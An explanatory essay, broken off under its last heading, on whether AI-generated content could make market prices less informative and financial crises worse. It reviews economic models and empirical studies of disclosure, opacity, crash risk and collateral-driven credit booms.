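# Could AI-generated content degrade market information and amplify financial instability?

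## How does information reach market prices, and how could AI interfere?

Synthetic content is text, images, audio or video that an AI system has produced, whether true or false. In finance it includes share research, summaries of company reports, social media posts and forged announcements. Large language models (LLMs) produce much of the text. These are AI systems trained on text that can write, summarise and answer questions, and people can also set them up to trade. Central banks and economists worry that synthetic content will leave investors with worse information about what they buy. They also worry that worse information will make financial crises more frequent or more severe, though it would not necessarily do so.

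A share is a claim on part of a company's future profits. Its fundamental value is what it is worth given the income the company will actually produce, which nobody knows when they trade. Investors estimate this value from the information they can find, and the price settles where their buying and selling balance. Price informativeness is how closely prices track fundamental value and how well they predict later earnings.

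### From the accounts to the price

Suppose a US company that makes industrial pumps has shares trading at $50. A large customer cancels its orders, and the company's quarterly profit comes to 80 cents a share when analysts expected a dollar. The accounts department learns this first. Senior managers go over the figures, and so does an outside auditor. Auditors test a company's annual accounts against samples of the underlying records, but they review quarterly figures less thoroughly, mostly by questioning management and comparing the figures with earlier periods.

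The company then publishes a press release and a quarterly report. The chief executive and finance chief must certify the report. Both documents are disclosure, which is information that a company or government publishes about itself, by legal duty or by choice. They go into the public database of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator. SEC staff read filings after publication rather than approving them beforehand, and the law requires them to review each listed company at least once every three years.

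Opacity is the degree to which outsiders cannot learn the true condition of a firm, bank or country from published information. The pump maker, for example, might report the lost orders but not that a second customer is wavering. Opacity can be legal, and it can come from complexity as well as from withheld information. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) describes the financing of AI companies as opaque because the companies have interlinked owners and have committed to buy from and finance one another.

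News agencies publish headlines within seconds of the release. Software has written many routine earnings stories for over a decade (the Associated Press began in 2014). When a journalist writes the story, an editor may check it against the release, but nobody in the newsroom audits the pump maker again. Next, a brokerage analyst cuts a forecast of next year's profit and sends clients a note once a supervisor has approved it. Amateur commentary follows, and how carefully it is checked varies widely. *AI, Opinion Ecosystems, and Finance* (Hirshleifer, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compares two sources of such commentary. Seeking Alpha, a subscription site for share research, has a team of more than 60 editors that reviews every article before publication, while posts on WallStreetBets, a Reddit forum, go up without review.

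A pension fund manager then reads the analyst's note, decides that the shares are worth $46 and sells. Her broker's systems check that the order is within its limits, but not whether her reasons are sound. Other investors see the price falling and sell without having read anything. They are herding, which means following other investors' actions instead of using their own information. The exchange may pause trading after a violent move, but it doesn't compare the price with fundamental value. Some investors do, because they can make money when the price is wrong. Their research also costs money, which limits how accurate prices can get.

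### Why prices cannot reveal everything

Investors will pay for research only if prices are inaccurate enough for them to recover the cost by trading. If prices already reflected everything anyone could find out, an investor who spent $10,000 studying the pump maker would learn nothing she couldn't have inferred from the price for free, so neither she nor anyone else would spend the money. But if nobody did the research, prices would reflect none of it, and the first person to do it would make a profit. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) models this problem and shows that the model has no competitive equilibrium if information is costly and prices reveal all of it.

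The model has one risky asset. Its return is u = θ + ε, where a trader can learn θ by paying a cost c, and nobody can foresee ε. Informed traders buy when θ is high, which pushes the price up, and uninformed traders try to work backwards from the price to θ. They cannot do so exactly, because the supply of the asset also varies at random: a high price may mean good news or merely few sellers. Traders go on paying for information until the informed and the uninformed do equally well. At that point

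1 − ρ² = (e^(2ac) − 1) / n

Here ρ² measures how much of θ the price reveals (1 would be all of it), a is the traders' aversion to risk, and n is the quality of the information, defined as the variance of θ divided by the variance of ε. Suppose n is 1, and a and c are such that ρ² is 0.80. Halving c, the cost of information, raises ρ² to about 0.90, while halving the quality instead lowers it to 0.60. Halving both gives about 0.81, so research that becomes cheaper and worse at the same time may leave prices no more informative than before.

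The amount of random noise does not appear in the formula. More noise hides what informed traders are doing, so being informed becomes more profitable and more people pay for research. In the model, the extra research exactly offsets the added noise. This is mildly reassuring about AI-written chatter that only makes some people trade at random, but not about content that makes the truth more expensive to find or corrupts the research itself, since those change c and n. The model also assumes that informed traders actually observe θ and that everyone else has learned from experience how prices relate to returns, and someone who trades on a forged filing fits neither description.

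By the same formula, prices get better if AI lowers c and leaves n unchanged. Thierry Foucault, a finance professor at HEC Paris, made this optimistic case on the panel in the Atlanta Fed's *How Will AI Transform Financial Markets?* (2026). He argued that AI makes financial information cheaper to produce, so investors can have more precise signals about future profits, and banks and venture capitalists can choose better projects.

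Foucault also gave reasons for doubt. Trading firms can point AI at market data, which are informative only because somebody else has researched the companies, and this reduces that person's profit. Fast trading on rough signals also reduces the reward for slow, careful work. Newer data sources mostly help predict the next quarter or the next year. With Olivier Dessaint and Laurent Frésard, Foucault found that US share analysts' short-term earnings forecasts had improved over the long run, while their forecasts for two or more years ahead had got worse, and that the change was connected with the new data. This finding concerns data rather than LLMs, but it means that any claim that prices are "more informative" should specify a time horizon, since prices could become better guides to next quarter's profit and worse guides to profits in four years.

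### When a wrong price becomes instability

Volatility is the size of price swings, while financial instability is a separate and worse problem. The Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls a system stable when banks, other lenders and markets can supply households and businesses with the financing they need even after a bad shock. In an unstable system, a shock cuts that financing off. *Defining Financial Stability* (Schinasi, 2004) treats stability as a continuum, so a system can become more fragile long before it fails.

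On 6 May 2010 US share prices plunged, then recovered most of the loss within the hour. In *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, written for the European Union's Systemic Risk Board, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) judge that such flash crashes have so far had limited effects on the financial system, because prices recovered quickly and few institutions suffered. By that standard, volatility and less informative prices can both do harm without threatening the financial system, since neither has to stop banks from lending. A fake headline that moves a share price for ten minutes causes volatility, and some investors lose money. If prices track fundamental value less closely for ten years, they are less informative, and the economy wastes capital.

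Borrowing is one reason some pricing errors grow. If a fund has $10 million of its own money and $90 million of borrowed money, all invested in shares, a 5 percent fall in the shares wipes out half of its own money. Its assets go from 10 times its capital to 19 times. To get back to 10 times, it has to sell $45 million of shares, nearly half of what it has left. An investor without debts could wait. The sale pushes the price down further, which puts pressure on other funds with the same shares and similar debts to sell too. Even a manager who knows that the story behind the first fall is false has to sell if the lender wants cash before the correction arrives.

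Withdrawals do similar damage. Banks and many funds let customers take money out at short notice while holding loans and other assets that are hard to sell quickly. Depositors usually ignore their bank's health, partly because deposit insurance protects them. If something makes them doubt the bank, they rush to withdraw their money. The bank then has to sell assets at whatever price it can get, and it takes losses that depositors had only feared. The low sale prices also hurt other institutions that own the same assets.

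When prices stay too high for a long time, the danger builds more slowly. In the usual cycle, as Cecchetti and colleagues describe it, complacent investors bid up assets, which then serve as collateral for more loans. The loans feed spending and profits that seem to justify the optimism. When prices fall, the cycle reverses, and borrowers all try to pay down debt at once.

So the harm from any AI-made error depends heavily on how much debt and easily withdrawn money there is in the markets and institutions it affects. In May 2026, the Federal Reserve found that US banks' capital was near historic highs and their reliance on uninsured deposits was well below the peaks of 2022 and early 2023. But hedge fund borrowing was near its record and concentrated in a few large funds. The Fed's November report put hedge fund leverage at its highest since the data began in 2013, according to 樊 (2026)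 in *美联储重磅报告*, an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. On those figures, leveraged funds currently seem more vulnerable than banks.

### Three ways in

AI can interfere at several steps between company accounts and market prices, and how fast any damage would come depends largely on which step is affected.

Mass-produced analysis enters the market at the same point as the analyst's note. Writing a plausible note on the pump maker with an LLM costs almost nothing, so thousands of people can publish one. If readers cannot tell the careful notes from the empty ones, careful research earns less, fewer people do it, and prices move away from fundamental value. This would take years, and it would lead to a crisis only if three conditions held. First, the clutter would have to add more to the cost of accurate research than AI tools save. Second, the resulting pricing errors would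 have to run in the same direction across many assets, because overpricing and underpricing partly cancel out in a large portfolio. Third, investors would have to borrow heavily against the overpriced assets before enough of them noticed the errors. Without that borrowing, the errors would waste capital and disappoint shareholders but not cause a crisis.

A forger works much faster and does not have to fool the auditor. A fake press release or cloned voice enters at a later stage, where people mostly check whether a story matches its source and may have only seconds to check whether the source is genuine. For a fabrication to cause more than a brief price swing, people with a lot of money have to act on it. Debts or withdrawals must also turn the swing into forced sales before a denial arrives, or else the denial must be unconvincing, which is more likely if the target was already opaque.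 The pump maker's shares can recover within hours, but a bank that has sold assets at a loss to pay departing depositors cannot undo those sales when the story proves false.

Similar AI advice can mislead many investors at once, even if no content is fake and nobody is dishonest. If many investors put the same question to the same few models, they may get the same wrong answer. Such mistakes are called correlated errors, which different models or investors make in the same direction at the same time, so they do not cancel out. Unlike herding, correlated errors do not require investors to see one another trade. According to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), Weistroffer (2026), in *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry and the real economy*, found that institutions can share a risk even when they use the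 same AI technology for different tasks.

Investors who share a supplier may still make different trades. Foucault pointed out to the Atlanta Fed panel that the same algorithm gives different signals when it starts from different data, and that one marketplace alone offers more than 4,000 data sets. Similar advice can threaten stability only if the answers are alike in practice, the people who follow them control large sums and trade at about the same time, and too few investors have both the cash and a different opinion to take the other side. Grossman and Stiglitz found that trade dries up as traders' beliefs converge. A market in which nearly everyone has the same good information may therefore have accurate prices but very few buyers for anyone who is forced to sell.

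These routes can also combine. A forged filing might fool one reader in a hundred, but if it fools a model that summarises filings for thousands of funds, all of them receive the same false summary within minutes. Cecchetti and colleagues describe a similar scenario without forgery, in which an AI system generates a plausible falsehood, many investors take similar positions because of it, and fire sales and runs follow when they learn it is false.

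## Do opaque firms and countries have larger booms and crashes?

No one has yet observed AI-generated content degrade a market's information over a full boom and bust, but economists can check whether companies and governments that disclose less have had larger booms and crashes. More opaque emerging markets did, at least from 1997 to 2011. Among US companies, opacity predicted sudden falls in share prices in the 1990s and early 2000s, but most later data show no such relation.

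Most of this research is about crash risk, the chance that a single share falls abruptly and far. Economists measure it from the lower tail of the share's returns, meaning its worst weeks. Much less of the research is about boom-bust amplitude, which is how far prices or credit rise and then fall. Researchers can compare thousands of listed companies but only a few great booms.

### How hiding losses produces a crash

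The usual explanation comes from a model that Li Jin and Stewart Myers published in 2006. Suppose the pump maker, with its shares at $50, loses one customer every quarter for five quarters, and each loss takes $1.50 off the fundamental value of a share. If the company discloses each loss, its share price falls by about 3 percent five times. But suppose the chief executive fears for her job and hides the losses by recording the next quarter's sales early. In the second quarter, she has to replace the sales she already recorded and also cover the new loss. The gap grows every quarter, and by the fifth she cannot find enough future sales to fill it. She stops hiding the losses, and investors learn about all five at once.

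| Quarter | Fundamental value | Price if she discloses | Price if she hides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | $50.00 | $50.00 | $50.00 |
| 1 | $48.50 | $48.50 | $50.00 |
| 2 | $47.00 | $47.00 | $50.00 |
| 3 | $45.50 | $45.50 | $50.00 |
| 4 | $44.00 | $44.00 | $50.00 |
| 5 | $42.50 | $42.50 | $42.50 |

The hidden losses produce a single fall of 15 percent. Someone who owned the share throughout loses $7.50 whether or not the losses are hidden. Concealment hurts people who bought late. An investor who paid $50 in the fourth quarter would have paid $44 if she had known the truth. Concealment also hurts lenders who accepted the shares as collateral at $50.

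In Jin and Myers' version, managers hide a company's losses at their own expense. If the company is opaque, they can keep some of its cash in good times without outsiders noticing. In bad times they take less, so outsiders see steady results and the managers keep their jobs. When the losses exceed what they are willing to absorb, they stop, and the hidden bad news comes out at once. The model also predicts that an opaque company's shares will follow the market more closely, because managers absorb much of the gains and losses specific to the company.

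Jin and Myers tested both predictions on 40 stock markets from 1990 to 2001. In the more opaque markets, share prices moved together more and were more likely to crash. But opaque countries tend to be poorer and to have weaker courts, and a comparison of 40 countries can only partly separate these influences. Companies within one country share the same laws, so comparing them better isolates the effect of opacity.

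### Managed earnings and US share prices

The best-known test of this kind is Hutton, Marcus and Tehranian (2008), *Opaque Financial Reports, R-Square, and Crash Risk*, which covers US companies from 1991 to 2005. It measures opacity by how much managers seemed to be adjusting reported profits.

Profit differs from cash. If the pump maker ships an order in December and the customer pays in February, the sale counts towards December's profit. Accountants call such differences accruals, and managers have some freedom in setting them, for example when they estimate how many customers will never pay. Researchers predict a company's normal accruals from its sales growth and its plant and equipment, using the pattern among other companies in its industry. They treat the remainder as the managers' choice. If the pump maker has assets of $100 million, accruals of $7 million and predicted accruals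 of $2 million, the remainder is $5 million, or 0.05 of its assets. Hutton and colleagues added up three years of these numbers, ignoring their signs.

This measure is crude because a company that understates its profits scores as badly as one that overstates them, and an honest company can score badly after an unusual year.

To find crashes, they removed the part of each share's weekly returns explained by market and industry movements. A company had a crash in a given year if, in at least one week, the remaining return was more than 3.09 standard deviations (a measure of how widely returns usually vary) below its average for that year. If returns followed a bell curve, this would happen in 0.1 percent of weeks, and about 5 percent of companies would have a crash each year. The threshold depends on how volatile the share is, and many of these "crashes" are just very bad weeks. A share with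 a weekly standard deviation of 2 percent has a crash if it falls by about 6 percent, while one with a standard deviation of 5 percent has to fall by about 15 percent.

More opaque companies had more crashes. An increase of one standard deviation in opacity was associated with a rise of 1.73 percentage points in the probability of a crash, or roughly one extra crash a year per 58 companies. The effect weakened at high levels of opacity.

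The relation also seemed to fade after Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, following the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The act made executives certify their companies' accounts and increased the penalties for false ones. Hutton and colleagues suggested that managers were manipulating earnings less, or that companies could no longer hide as much. In either case, a disclosure law would have removed a cause of crashes.

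If so, crashes should have become rarer, but *A Critique of the Agency Theory Viewpoint of Stock Price Crash Risk* (Andreou, Lambertides and Magidou, 2022) shows that they became much more common. By the same definition, 5.5 percent of US companies had a crash in 1950 and 23 percent in 2019. Among the larger companies with data on executive pay, the share rose from 17 percent in 2009 to 27 percent in 2019, while average opacity fell by about 19 percent.

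Andreou and colleagues reproduced the original finding for 1991 to 2005, but found no statistically significant relation between opacity and crashes in the following year for 1974 to 2019 or for 2003 to 2019. The result was the same with several other measures of opacity, including the estimated probability that a company had misstated its accounts. They also found no significant relation among companies with weak boards and entrenched managers, where hiding bad news should be easiest.

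The rise in crashes alone would not refute the hoarding theory, because it could have another cause. Investors may now react faster to bad results, for instance, which would squeeze a month's decline into one week. But faster reactions would not explain why, within the same years, opaque companies crashed no more often than transparent ones. At the least, the link between opacity and crashes depends on the period. Many researchers have nevertheless relied on this link. Andreou and colleagues reviewed 94 papers on crashes from leading journals and found that about 90 percent explained crashes by managers acting in their own interest.

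### Annual reports that are hard to read

Managers who can no longer safely adjust the numbers might hide bad news in the text instead. Kim, Wang and Zhang (2019) tested this in *Readability of 10-K Reports and Stock Price Crash Risk*, using the annual reports that US companies file with the SEC. Their sample had 52,879 yearly observations of 7,012 companies from 1994 to 2014, excluding financial companies and utilities.

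They started from the Fog Index, a formula that estimates how many years of schooling a reader needs:

Fog = 0.4 × (words per sentence + percentage of complex words)

The Fog index counts any word of three or more syllables as complex. A report with 25 words per sentence and 20 percent complex words scores 18, roughly postgraduate level. Words such as "company" and "telecommunications" count as complex even though investors know them, so Kim and colleagues compiled a list of 2,028 familiar business words and counted them as simple. This reduced the average score from 19.7 to 13.0.

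Companies with less readable reports had more crashes in the following year, even after controlling for earnings management and business volatility. A one-standard-deviation increase in the modified index was associated with a 0.52 percentage point increase in the probability of a crash, while 22.5 percent of companies had a crash in an average year. Even if the relationship were entirely causal, making reports much clearer would prevent only a small share of crashes.

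Like Hutton and colleagues, Kim and colleagues found that after Sarbanes-Oxley, managed earnings no longer predicted crashes for companies as a whole. But they still predicted crashes among companies with hard-to-read reports. Managers may have been using difficult prose to hide what they had done to the numbers. This doesn't contradict Andreou and colleagues, whose averages combine readable and unreadable reports. Still, researchers can divide a sample in many ways, so a relation that appears in only one part of it needs to be confirmed on new data.

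A company may write long sentences because its contracts are complicated, not because it is hiding something, and complicated companies may also be riskier. But Kim and colleagues found that the link between complex reports and crashes was stronger where investors were less likely to sue and where managers had more to hide, for example when profits had fallen and would fall again the next year. Hard-to-read reports also did not precede sudden price rises, which they might have done if they merely indicated a volatile business.

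These data are too old to show whether LLMs will do more to produce fog or to help investors see through it.

### Does opacity cause the crashes?

A company may have unusual accruals and a convoluted annual report because its business is failing. In that case the failing business causes both the opacity and the later crash, and forcing the company to disclose more would not prevent its shareholders' losses. Researchers usually measure opacity the year before the crash, but this doesn't rule out a common cause, because businesses often deteriorate for years.

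Kim and colleagues tried to deal with this problem by comparing each company with itself over time. A company was more likely to crash after its foggier years, which rules out explanations based on permanent differences between companies. They also tested whether an increase in fog preceded an increase in crash risk. It did on two of their measures, which capture how lopsided a share's returns are. For crashes themselves, the result was weakly statistically significant, and only when they left out companies that had gone from a crash one year to none the next.

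Executives' pay offers another test of the theory that managers hide losses to prop up the share price, since those with many stock options (rights to buy shares at a fixed price) have the most to gain. Kim and colleagues found that fog predicted crashes mainly where the chief executive had large option holdings, as the theory implies. But Andreou and colleagues found that from 2003 to 2019, companies whose executives had stronger option incentives had fewer crashes overall. These findings could both be true if options encourage concealment in some companies and better management in most, but together they give the theory only mixed support.

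More disclosure does not always go with fewer crashes either. Sophia Hamm, Edward Li and Jeffrey Ng found higher crash risk at companies that issued more frequent earnings guidance, which is management's own forecast of coming profits. Guidance is voluntary, so managers can issue it at a flattering moment, and once they have forecast a figure, they have a new reason to hide a shortfall. Or perhaps companies under pressure from investors give more guidance. Either way, the amount a company publishes is a poor measure of how much outsiders know, which matters because AI makes it easier to publish more.

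Rules that force companies to disclose more would provide better evidence of cause. Sarbanes-Oxley was one such rule, but it applied to nearly all listed US companies at about the same time, soon after the technology bubble had burst, so its effect is hard to isolate. Many countries have also required companies to adopt international accounting standards. According to Kim and colleagues, a 2015 study by Mark DeFond and others found that crash risk fell after this change for non-financial companies, but not for financial ones. Some countries strengthened enforcement at about the same time, which may account for part of the improvement. The lack of improvement among financial companies is discouraging, given the damage that bank runs can do.

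### Do shares that follow the market contain less information?

Prices could also become less informative without any crash. Economists have often tried to measure this with synchronicity, or R², the share of the variation in a stock's returns that market and industry movements explain. If the pump maker's shares have an R² of 0.9, they move almost entirely with the market and the industry. That could mean investors know little about the company and trade it as just another industrial share. Hutton and colleagues found that opaque companies had higher R², as Jin and Myers' model predicts.

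That finding has not held up well. Datta, Iskandar-Datta and Singh (2014), in *Opaque financial reports and R²*, repeated the analysis and found that the relation changed over time. It also did not hold when they used a different statistical method for data that follow many companies over many years, or when they adjusted the measure of managed earnings for each company's performance. Their criticism concerns synchronicity and does not address the separate finding about crashes.

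Economists have also disagreed since the late 1980s about whether a low R² is a good sign. A share can move independently because investors are learning about the company or because they are trading on rumours. Datta and colleagues list substantial research on both sides, with some studies connecting low R² with transparency and others finding that US companies with poor information are more volatile and that countries with better information have higher R².

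Morck, Yeung and Yu (2013), in *R-squared and the Economy*, propose a way to reconcile these results. They treat company-specific volatility as a measure of how much happens to individual companies. An economy in which new companies keep displacing old ones would then have a low R² because a great deal is happening to individual companies, however well investors understand it.

On this reading, R² is a poor measure of whether AI is making prices less informative. Thousands of false posts about individual companies would lower R² by making their shares move separately, as real research would. Similar AI advice could raise R² by leading investors to trade many shares together, but so could accurate news about the whole economy. Researchers would do better to test directly whether prices predict later earnings.

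### From single shares to whole markets

Even if opacity causes crashes in single shares, those crashes are not financial crises. The standard definition of a crash excludes movements of the market and the industry, so a panic in which every share falls by the same proportion might produce no crashes. Fewer of the larger US companies that Andreou and colleagues studied had a crash in 2009, when the economy was only starting to recover from a global financial crisis, than in 2019, when the financial system was fairly calm. A fund that owns 500 companies can absorb a 15 percent fall in one of them. Lenders would have more to fear if many companies hid losses at the same time and then revealed them together, but these studies do not examine that possibility.

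The crash of October 1929 is more relevant, since the whole US market fell and no federal law yet required companies to publish regular accounts. Barton and Waymire (2004), in *Investor protection under unregulated financial reporting*, examined 540 stocks on the New York Stock Exchange. They found that companies reported better when their managers had stronger incentives to give investors good information. Companies that had reported better before the crash suffered smaller price falls during it.

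In a published discussion of the paper, Leftwich (2004) accepted the finding about incentives but called the one about price falls questionable, given the limits of the theory and the tests. The finding about incentives also casts doubt on the one about price falls. If managers chose how well to report, the companies with good accounts probably differed from the others in other ways too, and some of those differences may have protected their share prices.

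The result is also hard to apply to the whole market because it concerns how the losses of October 1929 were distributed among companies. Frightened investors may have sold shares in companies they could not assess and kept shares in those they could. If so, good accounts protected some companies partly at the expense of others, and the whole market would not necessarily have fallen less if every company had published them.

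Comparing countries avoids this problem but leaves fewer cases. *Financial Disclosure and Speculative Bubbles* (Jirasakuldech, Zorn and Geppert, 2002) searched for bubbles in the stock market returns of eight rich countries from January 1970 to August 2000. It looked for slow rises in prices followed by fast drops, which are typical of bubbles. Earlier researchers had ranked the countries on disclosure by asking 142 experts, with the United States first and Switzerland last.

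Jirasakuldech and colleagues found the clearest asymmetry in Germany, which ranked seventh for disclosure. In one test, they checked whether runs of gains and losses follow the same probabilities. They found no asymmetry in any country when they looked back over two quarters. When they looked back over three, they found some in Japan and Switzerland, but only when they measured Japanese returns in dollars and Swiss returns in francs. The Swiss asymmetry came partly from long runs of losses, which don't suggest a bubble. All three countries had low disclosure, so the results give the theory some support. But the researchers ran several tests on eight countries in two currencies, and a few positive results could easily be due to chance. Their data also end before most of the fall in technology shares in the US, the country with the best disclosure.

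### How emerging markets react to shocks from abroad

The most direct evidence on the size of booms and crashes comes from *Transparency Matters* (Brandão-Marques, Gelos and Melgar, 2013), a study by three International Monetary Fund economists. It examines whether bond and share prices in emerging markets, which are middle-income countries that have opened up to foreign investors, react more strongly to changes in the world's financial centres when the country is opaque.

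They measured those conditions with the VIX, an index of how much investors expect US share prices to swing over the next 30 days. It rises when investors are nervous. They measured opacity with several ratings of company disclosure, accounting standards, corruption and the transparency of government policy. Their data ran from 1997 to 2011.

On every kind of rating, the more opaque countries reacted more strongly. Brandão-Marques and colleagues give figures for a 10 percent rise in the VIX, say from 20 to 22, which they consider a mild shock. Such a rise increases a government's spread, which is the extra interest it pays to borrow compared with the US government. The spread rose by about 0.4 percentage points less in the countries with the most transparent policies than in the median country, and by about 0.3 points more in the least transparent country. For a government that borrows $10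 billion, the gap of about 0.7 points between the two extremes would cost an extra $70 million a year for as long as it paid the higher rate.

The estimated benefit of transparency was about twice the average weekly change in emerging-market spreads. For shares, it was almost two and a half times the average weekly rise in the main emerging-market index. The benefit was also roughly three times as large as the extra exposure to foreign shocks that a country would get from doubling its international investment flows.

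The evidence on booms is less precise. In a simple comparison, opaque markets had larger booms when world conditions were favourable and larger falls when they were not. *Transparency and the Global Transmission of Financial Shocks*, a later article by the same economists, treats this comparison as suggestive and relies on the VIX estimates for more systematic support. If spreads respond equally to rises and falls in the VIX, a fall would lower spreads more in opaque countries than in transparent ones, so opaque countries would have both larger booms and larger busts.

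Brandão-Marques and colleagues suggest that investors behave this way because they tolerate investments they understand poorly while their other investments are doing well. When markets fall, fund managers have to justify what they own, and an investment in an opaque country is hard to defend to a worried client. Opacity may also make it harder to tell a real change in a country from noise, so investors treat good news from New York as good news about Ecuador, for example. Managers and clients can behave this way without believing anything false about the country, because they cannot check.

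This study has one advantage over the company studies, because a small emerging market has little influence on the VIX and its own troubles are unlikely to have caused the shock. But countries with secretive governments often also have weaker courts and more corruption, which could explain part of the result, and some of the ratings measure corruption directly. The results held after the economists allowed for risk, credit quality and how easily investors could trade, but they could not account for every difference between countries. If a country published more statistics but its institutions stayed the same, its markets might therefore calm less than the estimates suggest.

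The estimates also cover only one kind of opacity, in which governments and companies withhold data or act unpredictably. AI-generated clutter could make official data harder to find or trust even if all of it remained available. If investors responded to both kinds of opacity in the same way, they would first sell the assets they could no longer check. AI would then amplify shocks it did not cause, and the damage would be hard to see until conditions worsened.

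Brandão-Marques and colleagues acknowledge that more public information could, in principle, also increase volatility. Traders may overreact to early official figures that later prove wrong, or rely so heavily on public announcements that they neglect their own research.

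## Can less information sometimes keep markets calm?

Less information can keep markets calm for a while. Lenders who cannot tell good collateral from bad may accept all of it, and credit then flows smoothly until something makes them look more closely. This makes the archival evidence on opacity harder to interpret, because an opaque market can seem stable for years before it crashes. Economists have also modelled how booms reduce the information available, and how investors can rely too heavily on a source that everyone reads. In all of these models, the damage occurs even though investors are rational.

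### Lenders who do not look

In *Collateral Crises*, Gorton and Ordoñez (2012) try to explain how small losses could have caused the 2008 financial crisis. They cite an estimate that top-rated US bonds backed by subprime mortgages (home loans to riskier borrowers) and issued from 2004 to 2007 had lost only 0.17 percent of their principal by February 2011, or about $3 billion out of $1.9 trillion. Yet Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve during the crisis, testified that 12 of 13 major US financial institutions had been at risk of failing within a week or two.

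In their model, firms borrow to carry out profitable projects. Lenders cannot verify a project's earnings, so each firm pledges a plot of land. A good plot has oil under it and a bad one is worthless. Neither the firm nor the lender knows which kind the plot is, but the lender can pay to drill.

If the simulation's numbers are read as millions of dollars, each of 100 firms wants to borrow $7 million for a project that has a 60 percent chance of tripling the money and a 40 percent chance of losing all of it. Of the 100 plots securing the loans, 92 are good and worth $15 million each. Drilling to find out whether a plot is good costs $350,000. A lender loses money only if the plot is bad and the project fails, which happens 3.2 percent of the time (8 percent of 40 percent). Drilling first and turning away bad plots would therefore save the lender an average of $224,000 per loan, less than the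 drilling costs. So nobody drills, and all 100 firms get their loans. If lenders knew which plots were bad, eight firms with equally promising projects would get nothing.

In general, a lender drills when

(1 − p)(1 − q)K > γ

where p is the chance that the plot is good, q is the chance that the project succeeds, K is the size of the loan and γ is the cost of drilling.

Suppose news then arrives that seven of the good plots have gone bad, and nobody knows which seven. The expected saving from drilling rises to $420,000, so drilling becomes worthwhile. Firms want to prevent it because they have to cover the lender's costs and may lose the loan, and they can do so by borrowing less. With a loan of $5.83 million, the lender would save only $350,000 by drilling, so it doesn't drill. Total lending falls by 17 percent, although 85 of the 100 plots are still good and nobody has drilled anywhere.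 If 12 plots go bad instead of seven, the loans would have to shrink so much that firms prefer to let lenders drill. Then 80 firms borrow in full and 20 get nothing.

The same news does much less harm if lenders already knew which plots were good before it arrived:

| Good plots after the news | Total lending if nobody had checked | Total lending if lenders knew the plots |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 92 (no bad news) | $700 million | $644 million |
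| 90 | $700 million | $644 million |
| 85 | $583 million | $644 million |
| 80 | $560 million | $617 million |

Ignorance therefore allows more lending in good times but causes a larger fall in bad ones, and it grows the longer lenders go without checking. In the simulation, one plot in ten changes quality at random each period, so if nobody rechecks, lenders still know the quality of 59 percent of plots after five periods but of fewer than 1 percent after 50. Gorton and Ordoñez found that the same shock reduced production more in period 50 than in period 5.

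Borrowers can get larger loans against collateral that is expensive to examine, so they have a reason to keep lenders ignorant. Gorton and Ordoñez argue that this is why complicated mortgage bonds became popular as security for short-term loans between financial firms. Unlike the managers in Jin and Myers' model, these borrowers know no more than their lenders, so they aren't cheating, and a law against false accounts would not help.

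Veldkamp (2012), in a discussion also titled *Collateral Crises*, liked the idea but doubted that it described 2008. Investors had thought they knew what each bond was worth, and that autumn they found that they didn't. This is a serious problem for the version in which lenders examine land and reject the bad plots, because those lenders learn what the collateral is worth. It is less of a problem for the version in which firms cut their borrowing to avoid an examination, because credit then falls without anyone learning anything. Veldkamp also pointed out that lenders who dislike risk would value unexamined land less, so information might increase lending. And if firms with good projects tend to have good collateral, examining the collateral would direct money to the better projects.

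### When rising property prices replace research

If the pump maker wants a loan for a new factory, its bank can investigate the project by studying the company's order book, or it can skip the study and take a mortgage on the company's land. *Collateral Booms and Information Depletion* (Asriyan, Laeven and Martín, 2022) models how banks choose between these two options.

When land prices rise, more companies can borrow against their land without banks studying their plans. These companies expand and compete for the same workers, which pushes up wages and makes every project less profitable. Banks then gain less from studying projects, so they study fewer. As old projects end and few newly studied ones replace them, the economy gradually loses knowledge about which projects are sound, but nobody notices because output is still rising.

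When land prices fall, companies lose their collateral just when banks know little about their projects. Banks want to study projects again, but skilled loan officers are scarce and can assess only a limited number at once. Output therefore drops below its eventual level and recovers slowly. Longer booms deplete more of the banks' knowledge and end in deeper busts. A boom that comes from higher productivity adds to that knowledge, because better projects are more worth studying, so banks enter the downturn with more information than before.

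In Gorton and Ordoñez's model, examining collateral, or the threat of it, causes the crisis. In the model by Asriyan and colleagues, the crisis prompts lenders to examine the projects they finance, which helps to end it. Both models can be right because they concern different kinds of information. "More information" is therefore too vague a policy goal, since more checking of collateral may set off a credit crunch, while more checking of projects may soften one.

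Asriyan and colleagues tested the central step of the argument, that banks gather less information about companies when collateral values rise, on listed US companies from 1993 to 2016. They measured how much banks knew about a company by how long it had been borrowing from its main banks, using data on loans that several banks make jointly. When the value of a company's property relative to its plant and equipment rose by one standard deviation, this measure fell by 13.5 percent of a standard deviation. A booming local economy could have both raised property prices and shortened banking relationships, so they also isolated the price changes that came from national interest rates, which affect prices most where land for building is scarce. The estimate hardly changed. The effect was stronger for smaller companies and those without a credit rating, about which banks have the most to learn.

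This is decent evidence that companies with valuable property have shorter relationships with their banks. It is less clear that banks know less about them as a result, since a company with good collateral might shop around for cheaper loans. Research that Asriyan and colleagues cite provides more direct evidence that US banks collected fewer audited accounts from construction companies during the housing boom before 2008. *Credit booms and information depletion* (Asriyan, Laeven and Martin, 2018), an article about an earlier draft, reported that investment during the bust, from 2007 to 2012, was lower in US states where companies that investors knew little about had made more of the investment from 2001 to 2006. That fits the theory, but states with big housing booms probably differed in other ways too.

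In this model, banks do too much research during booms. A bank that studies a project during the boom knows that the study will be valuable in the bust, and whoever owns the project can sell it for a price that reflects this. But each studied project also raises wages a little, which makes it harder for companies without studied projects to borrow, and nobody takes this effect into account.

Gorton and Ordoñez reach the opposite conclusion. In their model, lenders check too little because the benefit of a check lasts beyond the current loan and the lender isn't paid for that. Even so, they find that a planner would not always want to eliminate the risk of a crash, since the boom raises output. The two papers disagree mostly about whether people who produce information can collect its full value. Asriyan and colleagues accept that their model would also produce too little research if buyers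 could push down the price of a studied project far enough. Research on shares seems closer to the case where producers can't collect the full value, since prices reveal some of the findings, as in Grossman and Stiglitz's model.

### Mistaking popularity for quality

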